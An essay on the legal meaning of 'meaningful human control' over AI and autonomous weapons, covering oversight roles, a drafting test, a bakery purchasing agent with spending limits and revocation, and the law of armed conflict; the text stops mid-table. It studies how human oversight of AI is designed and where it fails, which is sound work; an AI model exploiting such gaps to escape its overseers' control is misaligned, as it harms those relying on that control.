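Contract law applies the word "meaningful" to choice. Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on credit from the Walker-Thomas Furniture Company in Washington over several years. The contracts spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned nothing until she had paid for it all. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take back the earlier purchases too. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a federal appeals court held that judges may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, which usually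 combines very one-sided terms with "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party. It sent the case back to the trial court for fact-finding.

Williams had signed the contract, and a signature normally proves agreement. But courts enforce contracts largely because people have chosen their obligations, and someone who cannot understand the terms, or has no bargaining power to change them, has hardly chosen them. An official who clicks "accept" on an AI recommendation is in a similar position if they cannot understand it or have no realistic way to refuse it.

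### How "reasonable" differs

Lawyers use "reasonable" for many of the same purposes as "meaningful". Kevin Tobia studied how ordinary people understand "reasonable" in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018). In his experiments, some participants estimated the average amount of something, others gave the ideal amount, and others the reasonable amount. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. People seem to judge what is reasonable by considering both what people do and what they ought to do.

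This matters if common practice is poor. Suppose most reviewers in a government department approve a machine's recommendations in ten seconds. The standard for "reasonable" review would then shift somewhat towards ten seconds. "Meaningful" seems less exposed to this effect, since people can naturally say that hardly any of a department's reviews are meaningful. This is a guess based on how the word is used, because Tobia's results concern "reasonable". Average practice can also affect the test for "meaningful" when courts explain that word in terms of what is reasonable. The judges in *Bounds* explained "meaningful" access as a "reasonably adequate" opportunity, and the court in *Williams* considered whether each party had a reasonable opportunity to understand the contract.

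### Which human, and control of what

Philosophers have found several ways to read the phrase "meaningful human control". "Meaningful" normally qualifies "control", but it could also qualify "human", in which case the question is whether the right person is in charge. A pharmacist and a passer-by could use the same controls, but only the pharmacist could tell a safe dose from a fatal one. On another reading, the phrase is about control over meaningful things. People might willingly hand over the timetabling of trains but still want to judge for themselves what is good or beautiful.

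The word "human" is no more definite. Control might belong to the designer, the operator, a government that limits where people may use the machine, or the person the machine affects. For example, a migrant whose file contains someone else's photograph might benefit more from the power to correct the file than from an attentive official. "Human" could even describe a style of control, in which case a machine that decided for human reasons would qualify even if no person took part in the decision.

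Choosing who must have control also affects what they control, since a designer controls the data a system learns from, while an operator may control only what happens to its outputs. A legislator who names both the person and the object of control removes most of these ambiguities, leaving the question of how good the control must be.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical answer comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe agoraphobic may see every reason to run into the street and help someone but be unable to, because the phobia does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond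 very well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One, which they call *tracking*, requires the system, including the people who operate it, to demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances.

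The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if circumstances were different. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are near a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were present and not when they were absent. One correct report is weak evidence of tracking, since a device that always reported "no children" would be right whenever there were none. The system must also track the commander's reasons, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change.

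Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well in tests, but it had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

The other condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon fails the tracing condition because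 no one person both understands the weapon and recognizes their own responsibility for its effects.

A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose a kennel owner installs a gate that should open for her huskies but stay shut for wolves, which would kill the neighbours' sheep. She has read that the software relies on snow to tell the animals apart, and she knows that her neighbours would rightly blame her, but she installs it anyway. The gate's behaviour traces back to her, but it does not track the reason for having a gate, because it may open for a wolf on a day without snow. Now suppose the manufacturer releases new software that reliably recognises the animals. Its programmers know of a few remaining weaknesses and assume that owners will watch for them. A new owner accepts responsibility for the gate but believes that it cannot go wrong. The gate now tracks well, but tracing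 fails because nobody both understands its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for it.

This account is much more precise than the word "meaningful" alone, but applying it still requires a value judgment. Tracking requires a system to respond to the *relevant* reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must first decide which reasons, and whose, are relevant. A self-driving car should respond to traffic rules but need not respond to the law of armed conflict. They also think a healthcare robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Two people can therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

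One of their cases shows how much depends on this choice. A commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack. On their account, she may well have meaningful human control, because the weapon does what she wants and she understands her responsibility. This makes sense if the purpose is to find someone who is answerable, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the concept as the kind of control that prevents gaps in responsibility. Such control is enough for a court to try the commander, but the people she attacked needed a form of control that would have stopped her. If a law requires human control to protect someone, the reasons the system must track have to include that person's protection.

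### A necessary step that provides no oversight

Baum and Laux (2026) explain in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person may provide no real oversight even when a machine needs their approval to act.

Baum and Laux classify human involvement by its causal role. A person is "in the loop", like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop", like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them. For example, a bank clerk is a gate if the bank's system sends a loan offer only after the clerk confirms it, and a switch if the system sends the offer after ten minutes unless the clerk objects. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, whereas a well-known scale of automation places the two arrangements on neighbouring levels, as if they differed in degree.

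Neither role amounts to oversight by itself. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone who has been systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without thinking acts as a gate but not as an overseer.

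The gate role requires only that no decision would have been made without the person's click, whereas oversight requires that the person would probably have stopped a bad recommendation. Someone who approves everything always meets the first requirement and never the second, so their clicks do not track anything, in the terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

Baum and Laux find the same contrast in European law. On its wording, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is concerned with whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing, which a token human step might be enough to avoid. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively. A well-prepared person who can intervene may therefore protect people better than one who has to approve every case. (British legislators have since written "meaningful" in front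 of "human involvement" in their own data protection law.)

Besides preparation and power, an overseer needs some independence of mind. Baum and Laux imagine an intensive care doctor who has long worked with a system that predicts which patients are in danger. The doctor can override the system but has gradually learned to assess danger as it does. The doctor may then miss the same patients the system misses, and a log of the doctor's powers would not show this.

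### Is the word empty?

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, blames the word "meaningful" for much of the lack of progress in more than a dozen years of weapons talks. Some people take "meaningful" control to mean a hand on the trigger. Others think an engineer exercises some meaningful control by writing targeting code long before a battle. He argues that a word with such varied meanings cannot support an international agreement.

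Holland Michel also finds "meaningful" too passive. A user may have every instrument of control, including a kill switch, without being constantly obliged to use any of them. He would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness or bias is affecting a decision. Designers could support this by requiring users to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target before approving an attack.

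The complaint about passivity is a good one, because many definitions of control, including Dennett's, describe what a person *could* do. An official who never reads recommendations may have the power to reject a bad one but doesn't use it. A test of meaningful control should therefore include some evidence that people use their powers.

"Mindful" is less successful at removing vagueness. Holland Michel calls it measurable, but he also suggests that investigators judge a user against "a reasonable standard of mindfulness", and two investigators could disagree about that as easily as about "meaningful". The word also covers only part of what control needs. An official who pays full attention will still deport the wrong person if the file contains the wrong person's record. Holland Michel accepts that it may be too late to change the vocabulary, and offers mindfulness as a way to judge whether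 control is meaningful. It works better as one criterion among others than as a replacement for "meaningful".

His complaint about vagueness applies to standards in general, and teachers of American procedure use cases like *Armstrong* to discuss it. The choice between rules and standards is a theme of the due process unit in Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials. A legislator could write a rule about control that requires reviewers to spend at least two minutes on each file. Officials would know what to do, and an inspector could check the logs.

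But a reviewer can leave a file open for two minutes without reading it, and the department will have complied. And while two minutes might be enough for a one-page file, it would be far too short once the system starts to attach a two-hundred-page history.

The prison library cases show how a detailed rule can become outdated. North Carolina's plan in the 1970s listed the printed statutes and law reports that each library would hold, largely following a list that professional bodies had approved as a minimum. If the Supreme Court had made that list a constitutional rule, a modern prison with an excellent online library and no books would violate it. Because the Court required meaningful access instead, judges could apply the same words four decades later to a room with two broken computers.

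But the word "meaningful" also made the law less certain. Kelly and Davis (1979), in *Prison Law Libraries Services*, examined 28 cases that followed *Bounds* and found that the definition of meaningful access was still unsettled. Linden reports that federal appeals courts still disagree about whether the prison's duty ends once a prisoner has filed a complaint. Rivera sued the prison staff over the library, and the appeals court agreed that his right to legal materials continued up to trial. He lost anyway, because the law had not been clear enough at the time for the staff to be personally liable. The vagueness protected the officials in this case, although people often defend vague standards as more protective than rules.

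Operators can evade a rule by following its letter and ignoring its aim. If the law sets a standard instead, they can describe almost any human step as meaningful and wait for somebody to sue, but a person who has already been deported is unlikely to sue in time. How much a standard demands also depends on who interprets it, as prisoners found after *Lewis*.

A legislator could reduce these drawbacks by following *Goldberg*, where the judges kept the standard and its purpose but specified a few things that every such hearing had to include. For control, the law could list conditions that must always be met, such as the power to reject an output and enough information to know when to use that power. The word "meaningful" would still rule out an arrangement that meets every listed condition but defeats the purpose, like a late hearing that puts the burden of proof on the wrong parent.

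## Deriving a test of control from a domain's own principles

The judges in *Goldberg* could list what a hearing on welfare payments had to include because they knew what the hearing was for. A drafter who wants a similar list for control over a machine can reach one in seven steps:

1. Name the act that has legal effect.
2. Find the principle that a human role in this act should serve.
3. Ask what a person must know, be able to do and have time for in order to honour that principle.
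4. Choose whose control counts.
5. Choose the object and the moment of control.
6. Set the threshold.
7. Decide who has to prove control, and what follows if it was missing.

The seven steps come from several sources. The second step, and the idea that the later answers depend on it, come from the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2023). The third builds on lists such as Article 36's, and much of the work on the fourth and fifth comes from writers on military AI and criminal law. The other steps generalise from the older cases on armies, personal data and property. The steps are ordered only for convenience, and a drafter who gets stuck at a late step will often have to return to an earlier one.

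### The act and its purpose

A system that handles loans or deportations produces thousands of outputs, but only a few change anyone's legal position. The drafter should start with those few, which can be hard to identify. In *Pintarich*, the judges disagreed about whether the legally effective act was a letter or a conclusion in an official's mind.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) faced a similar problem with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for states to enact if they wish. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that the law refers to a system's "actions" rather than its "decisions" because "decisions" might imply that a machine has a will of its own. The rule on unexpected actions covers the output people rely on, such as an offer to buy, but not the many internal operations that produce it.

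A narrow definition of the act makes it easier to find out whether somebody controlled it. A wider definition includes earlier choices that may decide the outcome, such as the business rules that determine which migrants' files reach an IPIC official. The wider definition is better if the last step is almost automatic, although it gives an investigator more people to question.

The drafter then has to ask why a human should take part in the act. Davidovic complains that people who call for meaningful human control seldom state its purpose, and so describe the control only in generic terms. She distinguishes five purposes, which lead to different arrangements.

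| Purpose of control | What it implies for the human role |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Put the person wherever the evidence shows that this works best |
| Responsibility and accountability | Make clear who answers for the outcome; that person may act at almost any stage |
| Morality and dignity | On most accounts, a person must be the last link before the harm |
| Democratic engagement and consent | The people affected must understand the process well enough to accept or challenge it |
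| Institutional stability | The appearance of control may be enough |

If the only purpose of human control is safety, the process should not include a person who makes the results worse. If the purpose is responsibility, results matter little. Davidovic accepts even an arbitrary assignment of responsibility, as long as it is clear, and under strict liability (liability without fault) the law could treat a machine's owner as the person in control. Accountability may require even less, because in some cases people only need to know why the outcome was A rather than B, and software can sometimes provide that explanation.

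Institutional stability differs from the other reasons for human control because appearances alone can serve it. Davidovic's example is an automated vehicle that keeps a human backup because this reassures pedestrians, even if it makes no statistical difference to safety. She leaves open whether this is a good reason, but it is a poor basis for a legal test because the test would require only token involvement.

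A drafter can use Davidovic's list to know what to look for, but must work out from the domain's own law which purposes count. Legislators often state their aims in the text, and courts give reasons, as the EU court did when it relied on "effective and complete protection" in *Google Spain*. A law may well have more than one aim. For example, a prisoner seeking parole has an interest in both an accurate risk score and the ability to challenge it, and a reviewer who makes the score more accurate may not make it any easier to challenge. The drafter can rank such aims or write a separate condition for each, which is safer unless the aims conflict.

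### Knowledge, power and time

What a person needs to know about an AI system depends on the purpose of their control over it. Suppose a hospital uses an alarm system that predicts which patients are in danger. If the purpose is safety, a nurse may only need to know the common ways it fails, to recognise when not to trust it. Someone deciding whether to install it on a children's ward needs to know whether its training data included children. If the purpose is responsibility, Davidovic suggests that the responsible person needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the system. Otherwise that person might never be justified in using it, and on some theories ignorance would excuse them when it went wrong.

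*What Makes Creation Human?* distinguishes causal control, the technical ability to intervene, from normative control, which requires an informed and justified intervention by someone with the authority to make it. A cleaner who can unplug a hospital's alarm system has causal control of it. A nurse who spots a false alarm but needs a consultant's signature to cancel it lacks normative control, despite having the knowledge, because the nurse doesn't have the authority.

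Time is the easiest of the three to check. An investigator can compare how long a competent person needs to assess an output with how long they have before it takes effect. If the time available is too short, the person cannot control that output, however well trained they are, and the drafter has to look for an earlier point at which someone could control it.

### Whose control counts

In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, Robbins asks whether each person involved has the control they need. This is a better question than who is "the" human in control, because a drafter can give different people different tasks. Operators see the circumstances of each case, commanders and managers decide where and when to use the system, and designers decide how it recognises things.

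Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, argue for more attention to the period before military AI is used. They propose "compliance by design", which means building the requirements of international law into a system during development. Other researchers at the same institute have worked on what this could look like. According to the Asser Institute's *New research papers artificial intelligence and warfare* (2022), Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outlined a hypothetical targeting system structured around the law's tests from the ground up.

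The argument for starting early is that some choices are hard to undo. An article in Just Security warns that if legal advisers are absent at the beginning, technical design choices will in effect settle important questions of compliance. If a system classifies anyone carrying a long object as armed, for example, its operator can reject individual suggestions but cannot change that rule.

Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, accept the case for early legal work but warn states against leaving it to their suppliers. They found that the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Palantir, Helsing and Lockheed Martin hardly mention the law of armed conflict. This evidence is indirect, since companies may have legal expertise they do not advertise. Their stronger point is that design alone cannot ensure compliance. A carefully designed system may still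 contribute to a violation if soldiers use it in surroundings it was not designed for or do not understand its limits. The legal duty also rests mainly with states, which need their own means of checking what suppliers tell them. The DILEMA Project's *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* likewise gives states responsibility for ensuring that private developers under their jurisdiction follow the law.

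A designer's early influence raises the question of when the designer should answer for harm. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) examines this question for crimes involving self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. In March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Accident investigators found failings by both Uber and the driver. By then the authorities had dropped their criminal investigation of Uber, and they later charged the driver.

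Criminal lawyers often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. For a self-driving car, this test covers far too many people, including whoever made the sensors. Many legal systems therefore narrow it by asking what the defendant could foresee. On Bo's account, programmers control a risk if they could understand and foresee it and it also falls within their "functional obligations", the duties that come with their role.

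A programmer who designs a faulty method of recognising pedestrians may meet both conditions. Bo puts failures of communication between cars outside the programmer's control, along with other people's mistakes in labelling training data. The programmer also does not control the risk that a pedestrian unforeseeably slips and falls in front of a car that is obeying the traffic rules. Control over the risk of hacking depends on whether the programmer could have foreseen the attack and should have guarded against it.

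Under Bo's test, a company could define its employees' jobs so that nobody is responsible for a foreseeable risk. For example, Bo arguably places the design of the driver's dashboard outside a programmer's duties, so someone else must have that duty if the law is to prevent drivers from missing a warning. A legislator can close this gap by making the company responsible for any risk it has not assigned to a named person. The test is also designed to identify who may be guilty of a crime, and does not show that anyone was in a position to save the pedestrian.

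### The object and the moment

People can control a system, a single use of it, a decision or an effect, and they can do so at different times. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which consists of the trust that people can place in the machine's performance. The US directive on autonomous weapons relies heavily on indirect control, through testing and verification before use. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as the operator intended should request more input from the operator or stop.

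Nobody could steer every drone in an emergency swarm individually, so *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) would leave the movements to the drones and have people and institutions control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classifications. They would also decide when a question must go to a person, intervene where feasible, and review what happened.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes a similar case for software. Its example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If the head approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of the secretary, and if she only reviewed patterns occasionally, she might discover a breach of confidence too late. The paper recommends that she set rules, values and conditions for referral in advance, then inspect the logs afterwards and revise the rules.

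The best moment for human control depends largely on whether someone can undo the act. A firm can usually return a box of envelopes, so a person may only need to check the order later. Nobody can undo a death, and *Armstrong* shows that even a reversible legal act may be hard to reverse once the burden of proof has shifted. If errors are irreversible and there is time to check, a person should exercise control before the act takes effect. If there is no time, control has to come from limits on where and how people use the machine. If no limits would serve the principle, the drafter should prohibit that use.

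### Threshold, proof and consequence

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) sets out a numerical measure of control. It gives a weapon five scores between 0 and 1, for how well the state using it can understand it, predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards, and then takes their weighted average. The paper describes its numerical threshold as a normative design choice that no court has adopted, and its researchers found no published study from which to take the weights.

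A single weighted score makes systems easy to compare, but it lets a strength in one area make up for a fatal weakness in another. If all five weights are equal, a weapon that scores zero on override and perfectly on everything else gets 0.8 out of 1, even though nobody can stop it. A drafter should therefore set a separate minimum for each thing that the principle makes indispensable, and use weighted scores only to compare systems that meet all the minimums.

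How high the minimums should be depends on the legal effect of finding control. In *Google Spain*, that finding imposed duties on a company, so a low threshold protected more people. If control is a condition for switching a machine on, a low threshold lets more machines run and protects fewer people.

The burden of proof should normally fall on whoever has the evidence. For AI systems this is usually the organisation that runs them or its supplier, since the person affected rarely sees the logs. The legal consequence of missing control should also serve the principle behind requiring it. Cancelling a deportation order helps the migrant whom the human role was meant to protect. But cancelling a contract because the buyer failed to supervise its own software would reward the buyer's carelessness at the seller's expense, so it may be better to hold the buyer to the contract.

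### One definition for every domain?

Some researchers prefer one account of control for all machines. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Calvert (2025) worries that different fields are developing the idea in different directions, and that the existing frameworks for weapons and cars are too specialised to use elsewhere. Calvert draws on the literature about defence, automated driving and healthcare to derive nine principles and a "domain-agnostic" framework. The principles include tracking and tracing, involving a broad range of stakeholders, and redundancy, meaning a backup for when part of the system fails.

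The framework arranges people and institutions by their distance from the machine. The user and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers and trainers, then regulators and society. Those close to the machine can improve their control by learning from experience, while those further away can change the design, the training or the law.

A common framework lets people compare systems and borrow ideas. A hospital could learn from the car industry's experience with remote supervisors, and a regulator could notice that nobody has trained the users of a new machine. The framework would be especially useful for a product used in more than one domain, such as a drone that both soldiers and rescue workers use.

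The objection to a uniform model is that the purposes of control differ and can conflict. If a machine identified lawful human targets more accurately than soldiers do, safety alone would favor letting the machine choose, but on most accounts of dignity a person would still have to make the final decision to kill. US policy already varies by domain. The Department of Defense requires human judgment over the use of force, whereas a 2018 Department of Transportation framework no longer assumes that a vehicle needs a human driver, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*. Requiring a person to approve each important action in every domain would ban driverless cars, while treating good test results as enough in every domain might permit a weapon to kill without any human decision. *What Makes Creation Human?*, which is about authorship, follows Davidovic in rejecting a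 uniform model for this reason.

The framework shows a drafter which people and connections to examine but leaves open how much control each person needs, which resolves much of this dispute. Calvert acknowledges that adding further detail "cannot be done effectively on a generic level" because regulations, processes and risks differ between domains. The user of the framework therefore has to make the decisions that make up most of a legal test. In healthcare, Calvert's example, this means bringing in patient autonomy, informed consent and the rules on medical devices, and specifying whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis.

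Domain criteria have problems too. The people who write them may protect their own industry's habits, and a new activity may have no criteria at all. The sensible position is for general law to require that somebody has enough control for a stated purpose, and for each sector's rules to determine what that takes.

A general norm could require so little that any arrangement satisfies it. To prevent this, the general law should make every sector state its purpose, name the people whose control counts and exclude token involvement. A sector could then decide that road safety does not require a driver, but it would have to say so publicly and identify who controls the vehicle's design and use.

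### A software agent that buys supplies

The steps are most useful where sector rules do not yet exist. For example, a small chain of bakeries might use an AI agent to buy flour, packaging and other supplies. The firm and all the figures below are invented.

The order is the act with legal effect because it can form a contract. Under Article 5 of the Model Law, a lack of human review is not enough on its own to invalidate a contract. Human approval is therefore not a condition of validity, and the drafter has to look for other reasons to require control.

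Agency law, the law on people who act for others, offers two principles. A firm should answer for what it has authorised, and outsiders should be able to rely on any authority that the firm's conduct reasonably leads them to believe exists. Under the common law, a secret limit on an employee's authority generally does not affect a seller who had no reason to suspect it. UNCITRAL adds that a business that uses an automated system bears the risk of the system's output, subject to reasonable expectations and fair dealing.

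These rules apply to software only by analogy, because UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. The analogy is useful because the bakery, like any employer, cannot watch everything done on its behalf. It fails where the work depends on informal understanding. A new buyer soon learns that the bakery never changes its flour before Easter, but *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that people must state such commitments to an AI agent in advance.

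The purchasing manager therefore sets these terms, and the ordering system enforces the spending limits separately, so a mistake by the agent cannot remove them.

| Term | Invented figure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per order | €2,000 | Caps the cost of one bad order |
| Limit per week | €12,000 | Stops the agent from splitting a large purchase into small ones |
| Price ceiling | 15% above the three-month average | Catches overpriced offers |
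| New ingredients | The manager approves each one | Protects customers with allergies |
| Review of the log | Every Monday | Finds faults before they repeat for long |
| Revocation | Either of two managers can stop new orders within a minute | Ends the agent's authority |

With a weekly limit and a Monday review, the agent can spend at most €12,000 before somebody looks at its purchases, so the bakery should choose a limit it could afford to lose. If the review took place every four weeks, the same limit would expose the bakery to €48,000. The limit also protects the bakery when neither manager is available to stop the agent. Without it, a runaway agent placing ten €600 orders an hour would spend €18,000 in three hours, but with it the agent has to stop after two.

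The manager doesn't need to read every order for flour, since the main purpose of control over these orders is to protect the firm's money. For new ingredients, the relevant principle is food safety, because a cheap flour that contains almonds could kill a customer with a nut allergy. A person therefore has to check a new ingredient before the agent buys it, however little it costs.

Internal limits do not determine what the bakery owes its suppliers. The Model Law attributes an order to whoever uses the system to place orders, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Relevant factors include who deploys the system, who controls its operating parameters and who benefits from it. All three point to the bakery, and it cannot disown an order merely because the order was unexpected.

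Suppose the agent is supposed to order 40 sacks of flour at €15 each but orders 4,000, and the spending limits fail. The bill is €60,000 instead of €600. Under an optional article of the Model Law, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it. A supplier that has sold the bakery 40 sacks a week for years probably should have known, but the same may not be true of a new supplier that mostly serves factories.

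The bakery should therefore give its suppliers notice that any order above €2,000 needs a manager's confirmation, and preferably have them agree that an unconfirmed order does not count as the bakery's. It should not tell them the price ceiling, because a supplier who knew it could charge 14% over the average every time.

Revocation also requires notice. A manager can cut off the agent's access in a minute, but under the common law of agency, a seller who has dealt with an agent may generally keep relying on the agent's apparent authority until the seller has reason to know that the authority has ended. The stop button should therefore also notify every supplier on the agent's list. Orders that suppliers have already accepted would normally stand, and the bakery would have to negotiate to cancel them.

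If a dispute reaches court, the bakery will need records of its limits, its notices and its Monday reviews. The reviews may decide the case, because if the log shows that the agent multiplied an order by a hundred in March and nobody corrected the fault, the bakery can hardly claim in April that it could not have expected another such order. However, the firm that supplies the agent may hold the log, and UNCITRAL notes that such information is not always available to the parties. The bakery should secure access in its contract with that firm before the agent places its first order.

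## Weapons: control that lets a person apply the law of armed conflict

The bakery could rely on a weekly spending limit because it could afford to lose the money. A commander who launches a weapon that chooses its own targets also sets limits in advance, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building. Under the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), the duty to follow the rules on attacks falls on people, and a machine cannot take it over. Human control is good enough under this law if it lets a person apply those rules to the attack that actually happens.

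### What the rules on attacks require of a person

Three principles govern attacks. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians, civilian objects and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules. The main treaty setting out these principles is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined it, but the principles are also part of customary law, which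 binds states without a treaty.

To respect distinction, a person has to know what is in the target area and what the weapon will react to. An autonomous weapon typically reacts to a target profile, such as a certain radar signal or the shape and heat of a tank, so its user needs to know whether anything else nearby fits the profile. A target's legal status can also change before the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be purely civilian again by the time of the strike. Tanks and warships are military objectives "by nature" and much less likely to change status. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons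 to such objectives.

Proportionality also requires a judgment of value. A sensor might count the people near a bridge, but the advantage of destroying the bridge depends on whether the enemy still needs it. A commander who launches a weapon at noon relies on the bridge's value at that time. If the enemy has withdrawn across the river by three, destroying the bridge may gain nothing that could justify even one civilian death.

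The duty to call off an attack is the clearest legal basis for requiring that a person be able to cancel it. That person also needs information, since a commander who has lost contact with a weapon cannot know that a school bus has stopped beside the target. But the law requires only what is feasible, and nobody can recall an artillery shell. Gunners can still comply with the law because a shell lands soon after firing, on a place that somebody chose, and little can change in the meantime. The less a person can intervene after launch, the more the attack's lawfulness depends on limits to its area and duration.

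An invented example shows how much these limits matter. Suppose that a vehicle the weapon's sensor could confuse with a tank enters each square kilometre of a district every two hours. A weapon that searches 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes will meet, on average, one of these new arrivals every two missions (4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 per mission). A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours will meet an average of 300 per mission. The commander may know the district equally well at launch in both cases, but in the second, that knowledge soon covers only a small part of what the weapon encounters.

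*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) sorts such requirements into five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and context control means control over the circumstances in which the weapon operates. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and context, those choices make the effects more predictable, and it is fair to hold people to account for effects they could predict. Awareness can fail because the user does not understand the weapon, trusts it too much or knows too little about the surroundings. After an unexpected strike, an investigator can work back through the elements to look for the one that was missing.

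### How much one judgment may cover

All these duties apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. The people who plan or decide on an attack must judge its target, its likely harm and its advantage. Article 36, the organisation that coined "meaningful human control", argues from this that the law expects a human judgment for each attack, so a machine should not go on from one attack to the next without a new one. If armies could describe a week of strikes by a swarm of drones as one attack, a commander could comply with the letter of the law by making a single judgment at the start of the week.

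Counting many strikes as one attack would also change what counts as proportionate. Suppose a weapon carries out 20 strikes. Nineteen destroy command posts without harming civilians. The last destroys an empty truck and kills 12 civilians, deaths that anyone who looked would have expected. Judged alone, the last strike is plainly disproportionate. If all 20 are one attack, a lawyer can weigh the 12 deaths against the 19 command posts and might well find them acceptable.

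The Protocol already forbids one version of this, bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were a single objective, but it sets no general maximum size for an attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the advantage from an attack means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. That makes sense for a bombardment in which many guns serve one aim, but it leaves room to argue about what counts as the whole attack. Article 36 is persuasive about why the size of an attack matters, but less persuasive if it claims that the treaty already settles how large an attack may be.

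A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for about ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted a report by consensus in Geneva. The report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

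The text around this description also refers to a "specific group of targets". Just before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the phrase for the record. According to the United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced and which may contain wrong words, it means a group that the attackers themselves have picked out, such as a particular formation. It does not cover a category of targets within which the weapon determines what to hit, so a weapon that does this counts as autonomous. On this reading, a salvo of missiles fired at one column of tanks differs from a missile that searches for any tank within a set area, because somebody has made a judgment about the particular tanks in the column, rather than only about tanks in general.

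The adopted description makes it harder to say what the person is supposed to control. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, but the final wording requires only that they operate together. In a network, as EJIL: Talk! points out, one sensor may find a target, another node may confirm it and a third may fire, and the combination can change with the circumstances. The chair thought the new wording meant the same as the old. If it does not, a commander may be unable to list in advance the machines she needs to understand. National rules could address this by making a named person responsible for each attack rather than for each machine.

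### Three roles and five levels

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who work on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, base their account of human control on three roles that a person should play. One is to act as a fail-safe, preventing unlawful harm when the machine goes wrong. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle, errors that a soldier would hardly make. A weapon that performs better than soldiers on average may therefore still need a person, because it can fail where a person would not.

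The person should also be accountable, so that somebody meets the conditions for criminal responsibility if an attack breaks the law. The person should exercise moral agency too, meaning that a being capable of moral choice decides whether another person lives or dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for all weapons and propose different levels of human involvement instead.

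| Level | What the program and the person do | When they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
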